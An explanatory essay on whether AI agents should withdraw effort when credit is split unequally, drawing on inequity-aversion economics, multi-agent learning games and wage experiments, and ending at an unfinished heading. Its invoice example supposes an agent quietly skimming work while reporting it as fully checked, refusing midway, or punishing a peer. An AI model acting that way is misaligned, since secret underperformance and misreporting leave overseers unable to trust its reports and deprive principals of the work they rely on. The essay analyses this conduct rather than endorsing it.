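# Should cooperating AI agents withdraw effort when they observe unequal treatment?

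## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own next action. Developers increasingly run such agents in groups, where one agent may get more reward, credit or computing time than another. Economists call the tendency to count such gaps as a loss inequity aversion, and they use it to explain why people turn down unequal offers even when refusing leaves them with nothing. Computer scientists have since built the same tendency into artificial agents, mostly to try to get them to cooperate. It is up to the people who design and deploy an agent to decide whether it should work less when it notices a gap.

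Suppose a firm assigns two agents, A and B, to check 1,000 invoices for errors. Both are language-model agents, meaning large language models that act over many steps, use tools and exchange messages. Each checks 500 invoices, with about equal care. Partway through, A reads in a shared log that the firm credits B with 70 percent of the work and A with 30 percent. Nobody has explained why. A could respond in roughly six ways.

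| Response | What A does | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Checks the remaining invoices as carefully as before | Nothing new |
| Work less, openly | Skims the rest and reports that it is skimming | That the checks are thinner |
| Work less, quietly | Skims the rest and files them as fully checked | Nothing, until errors surface |
| Punish B | Spends its own time on getting B's credit cut | Depends on the means A uses |
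| Object | Keeps checking carefully and tells the firm the split looks wrong | That A disputes the split |
| Refuse | Stops and says so | That some invoices remain unchecked |

Withdrawing effort means doing less or worse work on a shared task than one could, whether or not one admits it. If A hides the withdrawal, it is quiet underperformance. This reduces output and is also a safety problem, because the firm can no longer rely on A's reports. In costly punishment, A accepts a loss to reduce B's reward. B would be an odd target here, since the firm set the split and B may not know about it. An objection leaves the work intact. A human strike combines refusal with objection, which may be why people so easily confuse the two when they talk about machines.

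*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes open from hidden withdrawal. A model that declines all or part of a task may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping. "Secretly withholding full effort" is on the list of things a model should not do. Anthropic also prefers a model to raise concerns before it starts a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. A learned of the split only partway through, so a refusal by A would already come late.

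An objection also needs someone to receive it. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the firm. An agent can also fill this role. When one Claude model hands out work to others, Askell and colleagues treat it as their principal, and treat what the others send back as information, not instructions. If a third agent divided up the credit for the invoices, A's complaint goes to that agent first and may never reach a person. B is not A's principal, so A has no duty to follow B's instructions, and B cannot settle the complaint.

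### Treatment and effort in a machine

"Treatment" can mean several things besides credit in a log. In a simulation with learning agents, it usually means the reward signal, the number that training pushes the agent to raise. In an economic game with a language model, it means points, which the model typically just reads about in its instructions. It can also mean an agent's computing budget, how many tasks it gets and how dull they are, or the tone of the orders it receives.

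These affect agents in different ways. A smaller reward signal changes what a learning agent goes on to learn. A smaller computing budget limits what an agent can do, whatever its dispositions. If the firm halves A's budget and A then checks fewer invoices, A may lack the computing power to check more rather than be withdrawing effort. Tone can affect only an agent that processes language. We can infer fairly little about one of these from an experiment that varies another unless somebody has tested both.

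Effort also has several meanings. The simplest measure is the number of actions A takes, such as opening invoices or making tool calls. Other measures are the quality of A's work, whether A checks it (for example, by rerunning a sum that looks odd), and how long A keeps trying when a file will not open. These measures can give conflicting results. An agent that finishes in fewer steps may be slacking or may have found a shortcut, and an agent that opens every invoice may not read any of them properly. Withdrawal means doing less than one could, so any claim that A has withdrawn effort needs a baseline, ideally the same agent working on the same invoices with credit split evenly.

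### Equality and equity, envy and guilt

Equality means the same reward for all, while equity means rewards in proportion to something relevant, such as contribution. With 500 invoices each, the 70/30 split is neither equal nor equitable. If B had checked 700 of the 1,000, the same split would be unequal but equitable. But suppose B checked 700 only because the firm gave it a larger computing budget. Credit in proportion to output would still be 70/30, while credit in proportion to effort might be close to half each. Somebody therefore has to choose which measure to use before judging whether the split is equitable.

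This choice is easy to miss in the standard vocabulary. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, define an inequity-averse person as one who dislikes outcomes that he or she perceives as inequitable. They then treat the equal split as the equitable one. This is reasonable for the laboratory experiments they were modelling, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random. They note that in other settings, whom people compare themselves with and what standard they use are empirical questions. Inequity aversion in their model is also self-centred, meaning that a person minds gaps between himself or herself and others but not, as such, gaps between two other people.

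Software agents often do not start as equals. They may differ in abilities, access to resources or available rewards, so two agents can behave identically and earn different amounts. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, compare demanding equal rewards in such cases to a flat tax, which takes the same sum from everyone and so falls hardest on people with low incomes. An agent that reacts only to the gap in rewards will sometimes mistake a difference in roles for unfair treatment.

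Disadvantageous inequity aversion is a dislike of getting less than others, and advantageous inequity aversion is a dislike of getting more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, loosely call these envy and guilt, though they concede that the two aversions are reductionist models of those emotions. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), an economics paper, uses the two words as labels for the weights in the formula. Neither word implies that an agent feels anything.

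A can have only envy over the invoice credit, and B only guilt. B's guilt shrinks if B gives A some of the credit. A's envy shrinks if A's share rises or B's share falls, so envy can make punishing B attractive even when A gains nothing else by it. Withdrawal by the worse-off party is therefore mostly a question about envy. Guilt also matters, because a guilty B might close the gap before A does anything.

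### Two kinds of social dilemma

Whether working less does any damage depends on the task. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Hughes and colleagues give conditions for checking this. A group of cooperators must do better than a group of defectors, and better than a lone cooperator whom everyone else exploits. There must also be a temptation to defect, either from greed, where exploiting cooperators is more rewarding than joining them, or from fear, where cooperating among defectors is less rewarding than defecting along with them. Many dilemmas involve both.

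In a public goods dilemma, cooperating means contributing, or giving up something of one's own to provide a resource that everyone uses. Hughes and colleagues built a version of this dilemma as a small video game, Cleanup, for five agents. The agents collect apples from a field and earn one point per apple. The apples depend on water from an aquifer some distance away, which keeps filling with waste, and an agent that leaves to clean it earns nothing for the cleaning. The game starts with the water too dirty for any apples to grow, so if all the agents stay in the field, none of them can earn points.

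In a commons dilemma, cooperating means holding back. An example is Harvest, the same researchers' second game, which has apples but no cleaning. The chance that a new apple appears in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain nearby. It is 5 percent per step with three or more, half a percent with one, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but the group does best if its members leave enough apples unpicked.

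An agent that does less can hurt or help the group, depending on the game. Stopping cleaning in Cleanup reduces everyone's food supply, while picking more slowly in Harvest helps preserve it. But an agent that has fallen behind in Harvest can also try to catch up by picking faster, so a grievance over unequal rewards could increase activity and leave the group worse off.

The invoice job can involve both a public good and a commons. If A and B are supposed to review a sample of each other's work, that review is a public good, and A's withdrawal lets errors through. If they draw on one computing budget, the budget is a commons, and A can help B by running fewer searches. A log that counts only A's actions would show a decline in both cases.

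### Where a fairness disposition comes from

A designer can make an artificial agent dislike unequal treatment by writing that dislike into its reward. This is the usual method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once by trial and error, each trying to increase its own reward. The designer adds an intrinsic reward, which is a term that does not come from the task. For inequity aversion, this term is a deduction that grows with the gap between the agent's rewards and the others'.

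The comparison agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) show how much of this is the designer's choice. The researchers run one learning algorithm twice, once giving each agent only its own reward, which they label egoism, and once giving each agent the group's average reward, which they label utilitarianism. A further set of agents loses reward whenever others have earned more or less than they have. The strength of this aversion is an adjustable number, and Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values to find the ones that worked best.

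Language models acquire such behaviour differently, through training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model thereby learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. In one of their examples, a model that had completed only the first phase was given the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the post himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A model that can write this character has some representation of how a person underperforms out of rivalry. Human writing presumably also includes many people who complain to the boss, and many who accept the situation and carry on.

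Later training partly determines which of these patterns an assistant shows. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses its constitution directly in training, including in synthetic data and in ranking responses. But Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and not something developers must instil. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is even roughly right, a language-model agent may react to unequal pay without any developer having intended it.

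Evidence about one sort of agent therefore does not automatically apply to the other. The learning agent's aversion is a fixed quantity that the researcher knows and can set to zero, but a language model has no such setting. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had three chat models that are now old play trust games, in which one player hands over money and hopes that the other will return some. Telling a model to play a selfish or an unselfish person changed its choices more than switching to a different model or game did, so a finding about the fairness of language models may hold only for the prompt used. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that four models showed divergent preferences in the same games.

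A developer also can't easily adjust a language model's fairness without changing its other traits. Marks and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to write insecure code and that later expressed a wish to harm people. On their theory, training a model on a behaviour strengthens whatever sort of character would behave that way. Training A to skim invoices when B gets more credit might therefore change what kind of worker A is more broadly. A deduction in a reward formula can have side effects too, but the researcher knows exactly what the formula penalises.

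The two kinds of agent also differ in what they can observe and do. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a smoothed record of all the others' rewards at each step. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), inequity aversion in the reward broke down when agents saw less, because of a component that had kept it from failing under a full view. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest can move, turn and fire beams, one of which fines another agent 50 points and takes one point from the agent that fires it, but they cannot send messages. Such a simulation can show whether envy leads to fines or to idleness, but not whether the agent would rather have complained. Complaint is the response most readily available to A, which has the firm's address in its instructions.

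The reverse inference, from an agent that reads about its share to one whose reward depends on it, is just as unreliable. Reading in a log that its share is 30 percent does not necessarily lower any quantity that training taught A to raise. If A then reduces its effort, it may be following a familiar human pattern, which would be weak evidence about what an agent learns over thousands of rounds in which the gap reduces its reward. The structure of the task applies more reliably to both cases than the psychology does, because waste builds up in the aquifer when nobody cleans it, whatever led the cleaner to stop.

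## What formal models of fairness predict about effort

Whether an agent stops working when it notices a gap depends on how much it minds the gap and how much it would lose by stopping. Economists have formulas for this trade-off, and we can apply them to the invoice job by giving it some numbers. Suppose each agent that works adds 10 to a pot, at a cost of 1 to itself. The firm gives A 30 percent of the pot and B 70 percent, regardless of who worked. If both work, the pot holds 20, and after costs A nets 5 and B nets 13. If A stops, the pot holds 10, and A nets 3 and B nets 6.

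An agent that cares only about its own payoff would keep working in A's position. Working adds 3 to its share and subtracts 1 in effort, so stopping would lower its payoff by 2, however unequal the split.

### Envy, guilt and the decision to stop

Fehr and Schmidt start from an agent's own payoff and subtract two penalties. Call the payoffs of A and B a and b. A's utility, meaning the number that ranks outcomes by how much A prefers them, is then:

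utility of A = a − α × max(b − a, 0) − β × max(a − b, 0)

The first term is A's own payoff. The second applies only when B has more than A, and alpha (α) is the weight A puts on that gap, loosely its envy. The third applies only when A has more than B, and beta (β) is the weight A puts on that gap, loosely its guilt. In a larger group, A adds up its gaps with all the others and divides by the number of others, so a bigger group does not by itself make A more envious.

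Fehr and Schmidt limit the weights people put on being behind (alpha) and being ahead (beta). Beta can't be larger than alpha, because they assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Beta must also be less than 1, because someone with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. Someone with a negative beta would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but the model excludes them because they hardly affect the results of the games in question. Alpha has no upper limit.

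If both agents work, the gap between their payoffs is 8 and A's utility is 5 − 8α. If A stops, the gap is 3 and its utility is 3 − 3α. Stopping is therefore better for A when α exceeds 0.4, even though it lowers A's own payoff from 5 to 3 and halves the group's total from 18 to 9. An envious A accepts this because B loses 7 and A loses only 2. The higher α is, the less B has to lose for A to accept a given loss. At an α of 1, A would give up a dollar if B lost at least two. At 0.4, B would have to lose at least 3.5 dollars for each dollar A gave up, which is the ratio of 7 to 2.

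The threshold depends heavily on the split:

| A's share | Payoffs of A and B if both work | Payoffs of A and B if A stops | A stops if alpha exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 7 and 11 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 5 and 13 | 3 and 6 | 0.4 |
| 20 percent | 3 and 15 | 2 and 7 | 0.14 |

Below 10 percent even a selfish A stops, because its share of what it adds no longer covers the cost of working.

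B could close the gap by handing over some of its payoff. Each unit B hands over lowers its own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to B. So B gives only if β exceeds 0.5, in which case it keeps giving until both have 9. With a β of 0.4, it gives nothing.

Even a selfish B has a reason to pay A to keep working if it knows that A will otherwise stop, since A's withdrawal reduces B's payoff by 7. If A's alpha is 1, a transfer of 1 is just enough, and 2.5 is enough however envious A is. But B can make this offer only if it knows about the problem and has some way to pay. If A secretly skims its invoices instead of reading them carefully, B gets no chance to make the offer.

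Fehr and Schmidt apply similar reasoning to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the sum is 1 and the responder's share is s, accepting a share below half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder, and rejecting it is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20 percent when α is one third and 30 percent when α is 0.75, and it approaches half as α grows.

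An agent with an alpha of 0.5 would thus accept 30 percent in an ultimatum game but stop working over the same split in the invoice job, because a responder who rejects an ultimatum gets nothing, whereas an idle A still collects 3. An agent that tolerates unequal offers in a bargaining test may still withdraw effort if it loses little by doing so.

The formula covers only payoffs, so it also leaves out much of what matters to the firm. Skimming openly and skimming in secret both give A 3 and B 6, so A is indifferent between them. We can therefore use the formula to predict how much work A will do, but not whether A will be honest about it. An objection has no value to A unless somebody acts on it.

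### Where envy supports cooperation

Envy only does harm in the invoice job, but in other settings it can keep a group working. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a public goods game in which each token a player contributes costs them 1 and returns a smaller amount, r, to every member of the group. A player for whom r + β is less than 1 never contributes. The others might contribute, but they dislike falling behind the free-riders, and the higher their α, the fewer free-riders they will tolerate. In a group of four with r at 0.5, one player who never contributes is enough to stop everyone else from contributing.

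The effect of alpha reverses if players can see who contributed and then pay to reduce one another's payoffs. Envious players are willing to punish free-riders, and the threat gives selfish players a reason to contribute. Suppose there are four players, r is 0.4 and each unit of punishment costs the punisher 0.2. A single player with an alpha of at least 1.5 and a beta of at least 0.6 can then sustain full contributions from all four.

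This doesn't carry over to A and B. Punishment can change a free-rider's behaviour because the free-rider got ahead by not contributing, but B is already working and got ahead because the firm favours it. If A could fine B at the same price, an A with an alpha above 0.25 would keep working and fine B 10 at a cost of 2. Each would end up with 3, for a total of 6, which is even less than the 9 they would have if A stopped working. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that if a public good is worth much more to some players than to others, cooperation may fail even when players can punish.

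### Merit, need and chance

The formula has no term for how a gap arose. B might get 70 percent because it did better work, because it needs more resources for its next task, or because the firm flipped a coin. In each case, A compares 5 with 13 and makes the same decision.

*Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2024), points out a partial exception for effort. Payoffs in the formula are net of costs, so those who bear higher costs get some credit for them. If B's work cost it 9 instead of 1, B would net 5, the same as A, and A would have nothing to envy. But if B produces more at the same cost, A makes no allowance for the extra output.

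In *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck describe a possible fix for software agents. They give each agent a priority number, which can stand for need or some other claim, and in the simplest case divide its payoff by that number before comparing payoffs. If B's priority is 2.6 times A's, B's 13 counts as 5 and the gap disappears. They made the change partly because people in a survey said they would give a poorer partner more than half of a sum, which the plain formula never predicts. The method assumes that the priorities are true and that every agent knows them, but in the invoice job A has no explanation of the split.

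In the equity theory that the psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed in the 1960s, people compare the ratio of their outcomes to their inputs with someone else's ratio, and feel unfairly treated if the two differ. Suppose an agent's outcome is its share of the pot and its input is the work it does. If both agents work fully, A gets 6 per unit of work and B gets 14. A can equalize the ratios by cutting its work to three sevenths of the full amount, about 43 percent. A then gets 4.3 and B gets 10, so each receives 10 per unit of work.

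In Fehr and Schmidt's model, A either works fully or stops, because its payoff and its envy both change linearly with effort. In equity theory, by contrast, A works less but does not stop, because stopping would give it 3 for no work and make it the overpaid agent. The group's total after costs then falls from 18 to about 13, compared with 9 if A stops. If B had done 70 percent of the work, the two ratios would already match, and A would keep working as before.

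But almost anything can count as an input, which Fehr and Charness say makes the theory's predictions rather malleable. People also disagree about what should count. Cappelen and colleagues allowed for this in a 2007 experiment that Fehr and Charness review. Pairs of subjects invested money at rates of return set by chance and then divided the proceeds. The researchers estimated that about 44 percent of subjects favoured equal shares, 38 percent favoured shares in proportion to investment, and 18 percent favoured letting each person keep what they had produced, luck included. So even if we knew how strongly an agent cares about fairness, we would still need to know which of these standards it applies.

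### Whether somebody meant it

In models of reciprocity, A responds to how someone treated it, and the size of its payoff matters mainly as evidence of that treatment. The economist Matthew Rabin published an early version in 1993. As Fehr and Schmidt describe it, people want to be nice to those who mean well by them and to punish those who mean them harm. They judge an intention hostile if the other person chose an action that gave them less than an equitable payoff.

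For the invoice job, the prediction then depends on who set the split. If B claimed 70 percent for itself, A has a reason to stop working, and B loses 7 if A does. If a coin flip set the split, A has no hostile act to respond to, so it keeps working for its own gain. In the original story, the firm set the split. A might want to hurt the firm by leaving invoices unchecked, but that would also hurt B, which did nothing wrong.

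Rabin's model does not cover that last case because it allows only two players. It also gives odd results when one player moves after the other. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, the second player may cooperate even after the first has defected. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's 2006 theory avoids this second problem. These models cover a single encounter, and an agent that expects to meet the same partner again may have other reasons to withhold effort.

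Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter. They cite an experiment in which responders held out for larger shares when a person chose the offer than when a random device did, so alpha, the weight people put on being worse off than others, differed between the two conditions. They left intentions out of the model to keep it usable in larger groups, and suggest that alpha can partly stand in for a wish to punish bad intentions.

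Other researchers have added intentions to the formula directly. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) describes a version by Bellemare and colleagues in which the weight on a gap changes with the other player's intentions. Suppose A has an alpha of 0.2, which rises by 0.3 if B arranged the split. A would then work if a coin flip had set the split and stop if B had deliberately taken the larger share, since alpha passes 0.4 only in the second case. The advantage for a designer is that A would not punish B for a decision that B had no part in. But A would need to know who made the decision, which a log that lists only the shares would not show.

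### Caring about the total and the worst-off

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people often care about the group's total payoff and the payoff of whoever has least, as well as their own. In the invoice job, if A works, its own payoff and the lowest payoff both rise from 3 to 5, and the total rises from 9 to 18. An agent with these preferences therefore works, whatever weight it gives each of the three.

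Such an agent is also easy to exploit. If the firm cut A's share to 5 percent, A would net 0 by working and 0.5 by staying idle. A selfish agent would stop, but one that cared enough about the total would carry on for nothing. Envy at least makes it costly to underpay an agent. As Fehr and Charness note, preferences of this kind also can't explain why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, because another person's gain never counts as a loss. (Charness and Rabin also consider reciprocity, which could explain it.)

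Their evidence still counts against the Fehr and Schmidt formula. In one of their tasks, subjects chose between 400 for each player and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. Half chose the second, giving up 25 and ending up far behind. The formula predicts that nobody with an alpha of zero or more would do that. Engelmann and Strobel concluded from experiments published in 2004 that aversion to inequality matters only to the extent that it coincides with helping the worst-off. But their subjects were economics and business students, and Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that people outside economics put much more weight on equality.

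### The dispute over the numbers

The formula predicts withdrawal in the invoice job only if alpha exceeds 0.4. Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. Their average alpha is 0.467, just above the threshold, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.302 to 0.642. Correcting for publication bias lowers the average to 0.340, and at that value the formula predicts that A would keep working. The median of the raw estimates is only 0.12, and about 40 percent of them are zero or negative.

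Estimates of alpha also vary with the type of task. Fehr and Charness report figures from a slightly larger version of the same analysis, restated here in the signs of the original formula. Average alpha is 0.266 when one person simply divides money and 0.727 in games where both sides make choices. The formula predicts that A works at the first value and stops at the second. Nunnari and Pozzi also found that alpha was larger than beta in only about 40 percent of the pairs of estimates, which gives little support to the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead.

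The harshest critics, the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, argue in a rejoinder in *Experimental Economics* that the data do not support the claims made for inequity aversion. They complain, for example, that Fehr and Schmidt changed the model's parameters to suit new data. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an alpha of 0 and the rest have 0.5 or more. In three later papers they assumed that 60 percent have an alpha of 0 and 40 percent have an alpha of 2. A has a 70 percent chance of stopping work if we draw it at random from the first population, and a 40 percent chance if we draw it from the second.

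Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the one correct distribution and had called their original test of the model crude. They simplified the distribution because solving the later games with four types of people would have been very tedious, and they used the same simplified version in all three papers. Binmore and Shaked favour an alternative in which the framing of an experiment triggers one of many social norms. Fehr and Schmidt argued that, without a theory of which norm applies when, this alternative can explain any result after the fact. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged their facts.

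Fehr and Schmidt have a good defence against the charge that they refit the model to each new experiment. But the gap between 70 and 40 percent still makes it hard to predict how often people withdraw effort. The formula is more useful for predicting whether a change makes withdrawal more or less likely. Under the formula, for instance, people are more likely to withdraw effort when their share is smaller or when they lose less by stopping.

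The formula's linearity is another known weakness. When one person decides how much of a sum to give another, the formula predicts a gift of either half or nothing, yet many people give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest letting guilt grow faster as the giver's lead widens, which allows for intermediate gifts. With a similar change to envy, the formula could predict that A slows down without stopping.

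Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to games played over time. Part of this dispute does not apply to learning agents like theirs, because the designer sets alpha and beta. Whether the designer has set alpha above the threshold for the task matters more than whether most people have an alpha above 0.4. That threshold depends on the split and on how much effort the work takes, so an agent that keeps working at a 40/60 split can stop at 20/80 with the same alpha.

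## What people and animals do when others are paid more

Nobody can set a worker's alpha, so economists infer it from how people behave when someone else gets more. In the laboratory, effort is a number that a subject picks and pays for, so it is easy to measure, and the researcher can control why the pay gap arose. In real jobs, discouraged workers sell less or miss work. This is closer to what a firm would worry about with A, but the reason for the gap is harder to control.

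### Choosing effort in the laboratory

Much of the laboratory work uses the gift-exchange game, which goes back to an experiment published in 1993 by Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl. An employer pays a wage, and the worker then decides how much effort to give. Effort costs the worker money, and the employer can't enforce it. On average, subjects give more effort when the wage is higher, whereas a selfish worker would do the minimum at any wage.

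Gächter and Thöni (2009), in *Social Comparison and Performance*, tested whether a worker's effort depends on a colleague's wage as well as their own. In their game, an employer pays each of two workers 10, 100 or 200 units of laboratory money. Both workers see both wages and choose an effort from 1 to 20. Each step above 1 costs the worker 7 units and earns the employer 18. The workers are equally productive, so the employer has no merit-based reason to favour either. Still, excluding offers that gave both workers the minimum wage, about half of the offers were unequal.

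The experiment had three versions, with a total of 544 first-year students in Switzerland. In the first, 108 of them played eight rounds with changing partners. Workers who got 100 gave about 1.2 units less effort when their colleague got 200 than when the colleague also got 100. Average effort at a wage of 100 was 4.75. Workers who got more than their colleague did not work harder because of it. The evidence on underpaid workers comes almost entirely from the comparison at a wage of 100, because most workers who got only 10 were already giving the minimum effort and could not give less.

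In the second version, 185 workers wrote down in advance how much effort they would give for each of the nine possible pairs of wages. The drop was smaller, about 0.6 units from a level of roughly 5. Workers reacted to their colleague's wage about one fifth as strongly as to their own.

But that average combines people who reacted in opposite ways. A quarter of the workers chose the minimum effort whatever the wages were. Among the rest, 28 percent gave less effort the more their colleague was paid, while 14 percent gave more, apparently to reward the employer for treating the colleague well. Another 20 percent ignored the colleague's wage, and 10 percent worked hardest when the wages were equal. The others followed no clear pattern.

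In the third version, a random device set the wages, with each combination as likely as it had been when employers chose. From the difference in effort, Gächter and Thöni concluded that the lower-paid workers had been reacting to the employer's decision to discriminate, not to the gap in pay. A fixed aversion to being paid less than others would predict the same drop in effort whether employers or chance set the wages, so the result favours models of reciprocity over plain inequity aversion.

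Other experiments suggest that workers' reactions also depend on whom they compare themselves with and what they compare. Gary Charness and Peter Kuhn ran a similar game in 2007 with workers who differed in productivity and found no systematic reaction to a colleague's wage. Gächter and Thöni suspect that people compare wages more when they are equally productive. Workers may also compare changes in pay. In *Wage Differences Matter*, a laboratory study from 2020, subjects whose wages were cut increased their effort when they learned that others had taken a larger cut.

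### Matching, punishing and taking

A worker who slows down because of unequal pay can look like a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes only if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr identified such people in 2001 by asking subjects in a public goods game how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. Some subjects gave more when the rest of the group gave more, while others always gave nothing.

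Conditional cooperators, though, respond to others' effort rather than their rewards. B checks its 500 invoices carefully, so a conditional cooperator in A's place would have no reason to stop. It would have a reason if B skimmed its half, even if both got equal credit.

Whether people pay to punish someone also depends largely on how that person behaved. In a public goods experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, subjects could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. Many paid to fine free-riders they would not meet again, and contributions were higher than when nobody could punish. The free-riders had behaved worse than the others and also earned more, so either reciprocity or envy could explain the fines.

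Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is another form of costly punishment, and there too the person who benefits from the unequal split has usually chosen it. People rarely reject offers that give them the larger share, but they become more willing to after making decisions on behalf of someone who rejects such offers. This aspect of fairness therefore seems fairly easy to teach.

An experiment by Stringhi (2026) removed the bad conduct and kept the gap. It used a simple trust game, in which a trustor chooses whether to stop or continue while a trustee chooses whether to share or take. Half of the subjects played an equal version and half an unequal one:

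| Choices | Equal version: trustor and trustee get | Unequal version: trustor and trustee get |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stops | €4 and €4 | €8 and €4 |
| Trustor continues, trustee shares | €8 and €8 | €16 and €8 |
| Trustor continues, trustee takes | €0 and €11 | €0 and €11 |

The trustee's own payoffs are the same in the equal and unequal versions of the game. Students at Bocconi University in Italy, 64 as trustors and 64 as trustees, played eight rounds with a new partner each time. Trustees shared 44 percent of the time in the equal version and 20 percent in the unequal one. Trustors continued 34 percent of the time in the equal version and 14 percent in the unequal one.

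Trustees who cared about the total payoff would have shared more often in the unequal version, because sharing there gives the trustor 16 euros instead of 8. Fehr and Schmidt's formula correctly predicts less sharing. It uses beta for how much a person dislikes being ahead and alpha for how much they dislike being behind. In the equal version, a trustee who expects the trustor to continue will share if beta exceeds about 0.27. In the unequal version, sharing leaves the trustee 8 euros behind, which raises the required beta to about 0.42 for someone with an alpha of 0.2.

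The trustors partly anticipated this, guessing that 30 percent of trustees would share in the equal version and 20 percent in the unequal one. In both versions, a trustor who cares only about money should continue only if the trustee is at least 50 percent likely to share. So the better-off players also withdrew, because they expected the worse-off players not to cooperate.

By chance, more of the trustors in the unequal version were economics and finance students (59 percent, against 31 percent), but the drop remained in regressions that accounted for field of study.

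These trustees reacted strongly to a gap that no player had chosen, but the workers in Gächter and Thöni's third version did not. The difference may lie in who bears the loss. A worker who slacks in the gift-exchange game hurts the employer but does not lower the colleague's wage, so when a random device sets the wages, the worker has nobody to retaliate against. A trustee who takes cuts the better-off player's payoff to zero. When A and B share a pot, A's withdrawal also reduces B's payoff, so a gap that arose by chance may be enough to make an agent like A stop.

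### Lower pay and unequal pay

An underpaid worker may resent the low pay itself or seeing someone else get more. Experiments that changed only a worker's own pay are a useful starting point for separating the two.

Uri Gneezy and John List published an experiment on unexpected raises in 2006. Students signed up for six hours of entering library books into a database at 12 dollars an hour, and half of them learned on arrival that they would get 20 dollars instead. Slate reported that the better-paid students entered more than 50 books each in the first 90 minutes, while the others entered barely 40. The gap narrowed to 45 versus 40 in the next 90 minutes and disappeared in the second half of the day, so the raise increased effort for about three hours.

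Pay cuts can have large effects too. In another experiment, researchers hired people to catalogue books for an announced wage of 15 euros an hour, then told them just before they started that they would earn 10. Productivity fell by more than 20 percent on average.

In *Social Comparison and Effort Provision* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and colleagues measured how workers respond to a pay cut and to unequal pay. They assigned workers to pairs and paid everyone the same hourly wage, regardless of performance. They then cut the pay of both workers in some pairs, of one worker in others, and of nobody in the rest. According to Slate, the workers sold nightclub entrance cards on the street in two German cities, and the cut was from 12 euros an hour to 9, with essentially no explanation. Workers whose pay was cut sold about 15 percent fewer cards if their partner's pay was cut too, and about 30 percent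 fewer if it wasn't.

Roughly half of the drop came from the lower wage and half from the partner still getting 12 euros. Workers whose own wage stayed the same while their partner's fell did not change pace, so the experiment found envy but no sign of guilt.

By these figures, unequal cuts are also a bad bargain for the employer. Suppose each worker in a pair normally sells 100 cards in some period. Cutting one wage loses about 30 card sales, roughly the same as cutting both, but saves only 3 euros an hour instead of 6.

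Cohn and colleagues attribute the larger drop to social comparison, because the two kinds of wage cut differ only in what the other worker earns. But a worker who alone takes a cut may also think the manager has singled them out, and Gächter and Thöni's experiments suggest that this matters. So although the design separates the effect of unequal pay from that of low pay, it can't show whether workers are reacting to the gap itself or to the person who created it.

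### Whether workers can see the reason

In the card-selling job, the employer had no good reason for the pay gap. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) studied gaps that did have a reason, in a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers. In some randomly chosen production units, everyone got the same flat daily wage. In other units, workers who had been more productive at the start got higher wages. The experiment also compared jobs in which workers could easily tell how much their colleagues produced with jobs in which they could not.

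Unequal pay lowered output by 0.45 standard deviations where output was hard to observe, enough to move an average worker down to about the bottom third. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points. Workers on a daily wage presumably lose a day's pay by staying home, so some seem to have given up pay to withdraw. Unequal pay also made colleagues less able to cooperate, even when cooperation was in their own interest.

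These effects were not discernible where workers could clearly see that their higher-paid colleagues produced more. The firm had based the wage differences on productivity in both sorts of job, so a good reason for the gap did little to protect morale unless the lower-paid workers could see it. They appear to have judged pay by whether it was fair, and to have suspected unfairness when they could not check.

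If a firm showed A how much work B had done, it would only confirm that output does not justify the split, because A and B did equal work. Openness about contributions makes both fair and unfair gaps easier to recognise.

### Colleagues, managers and the decision to leave

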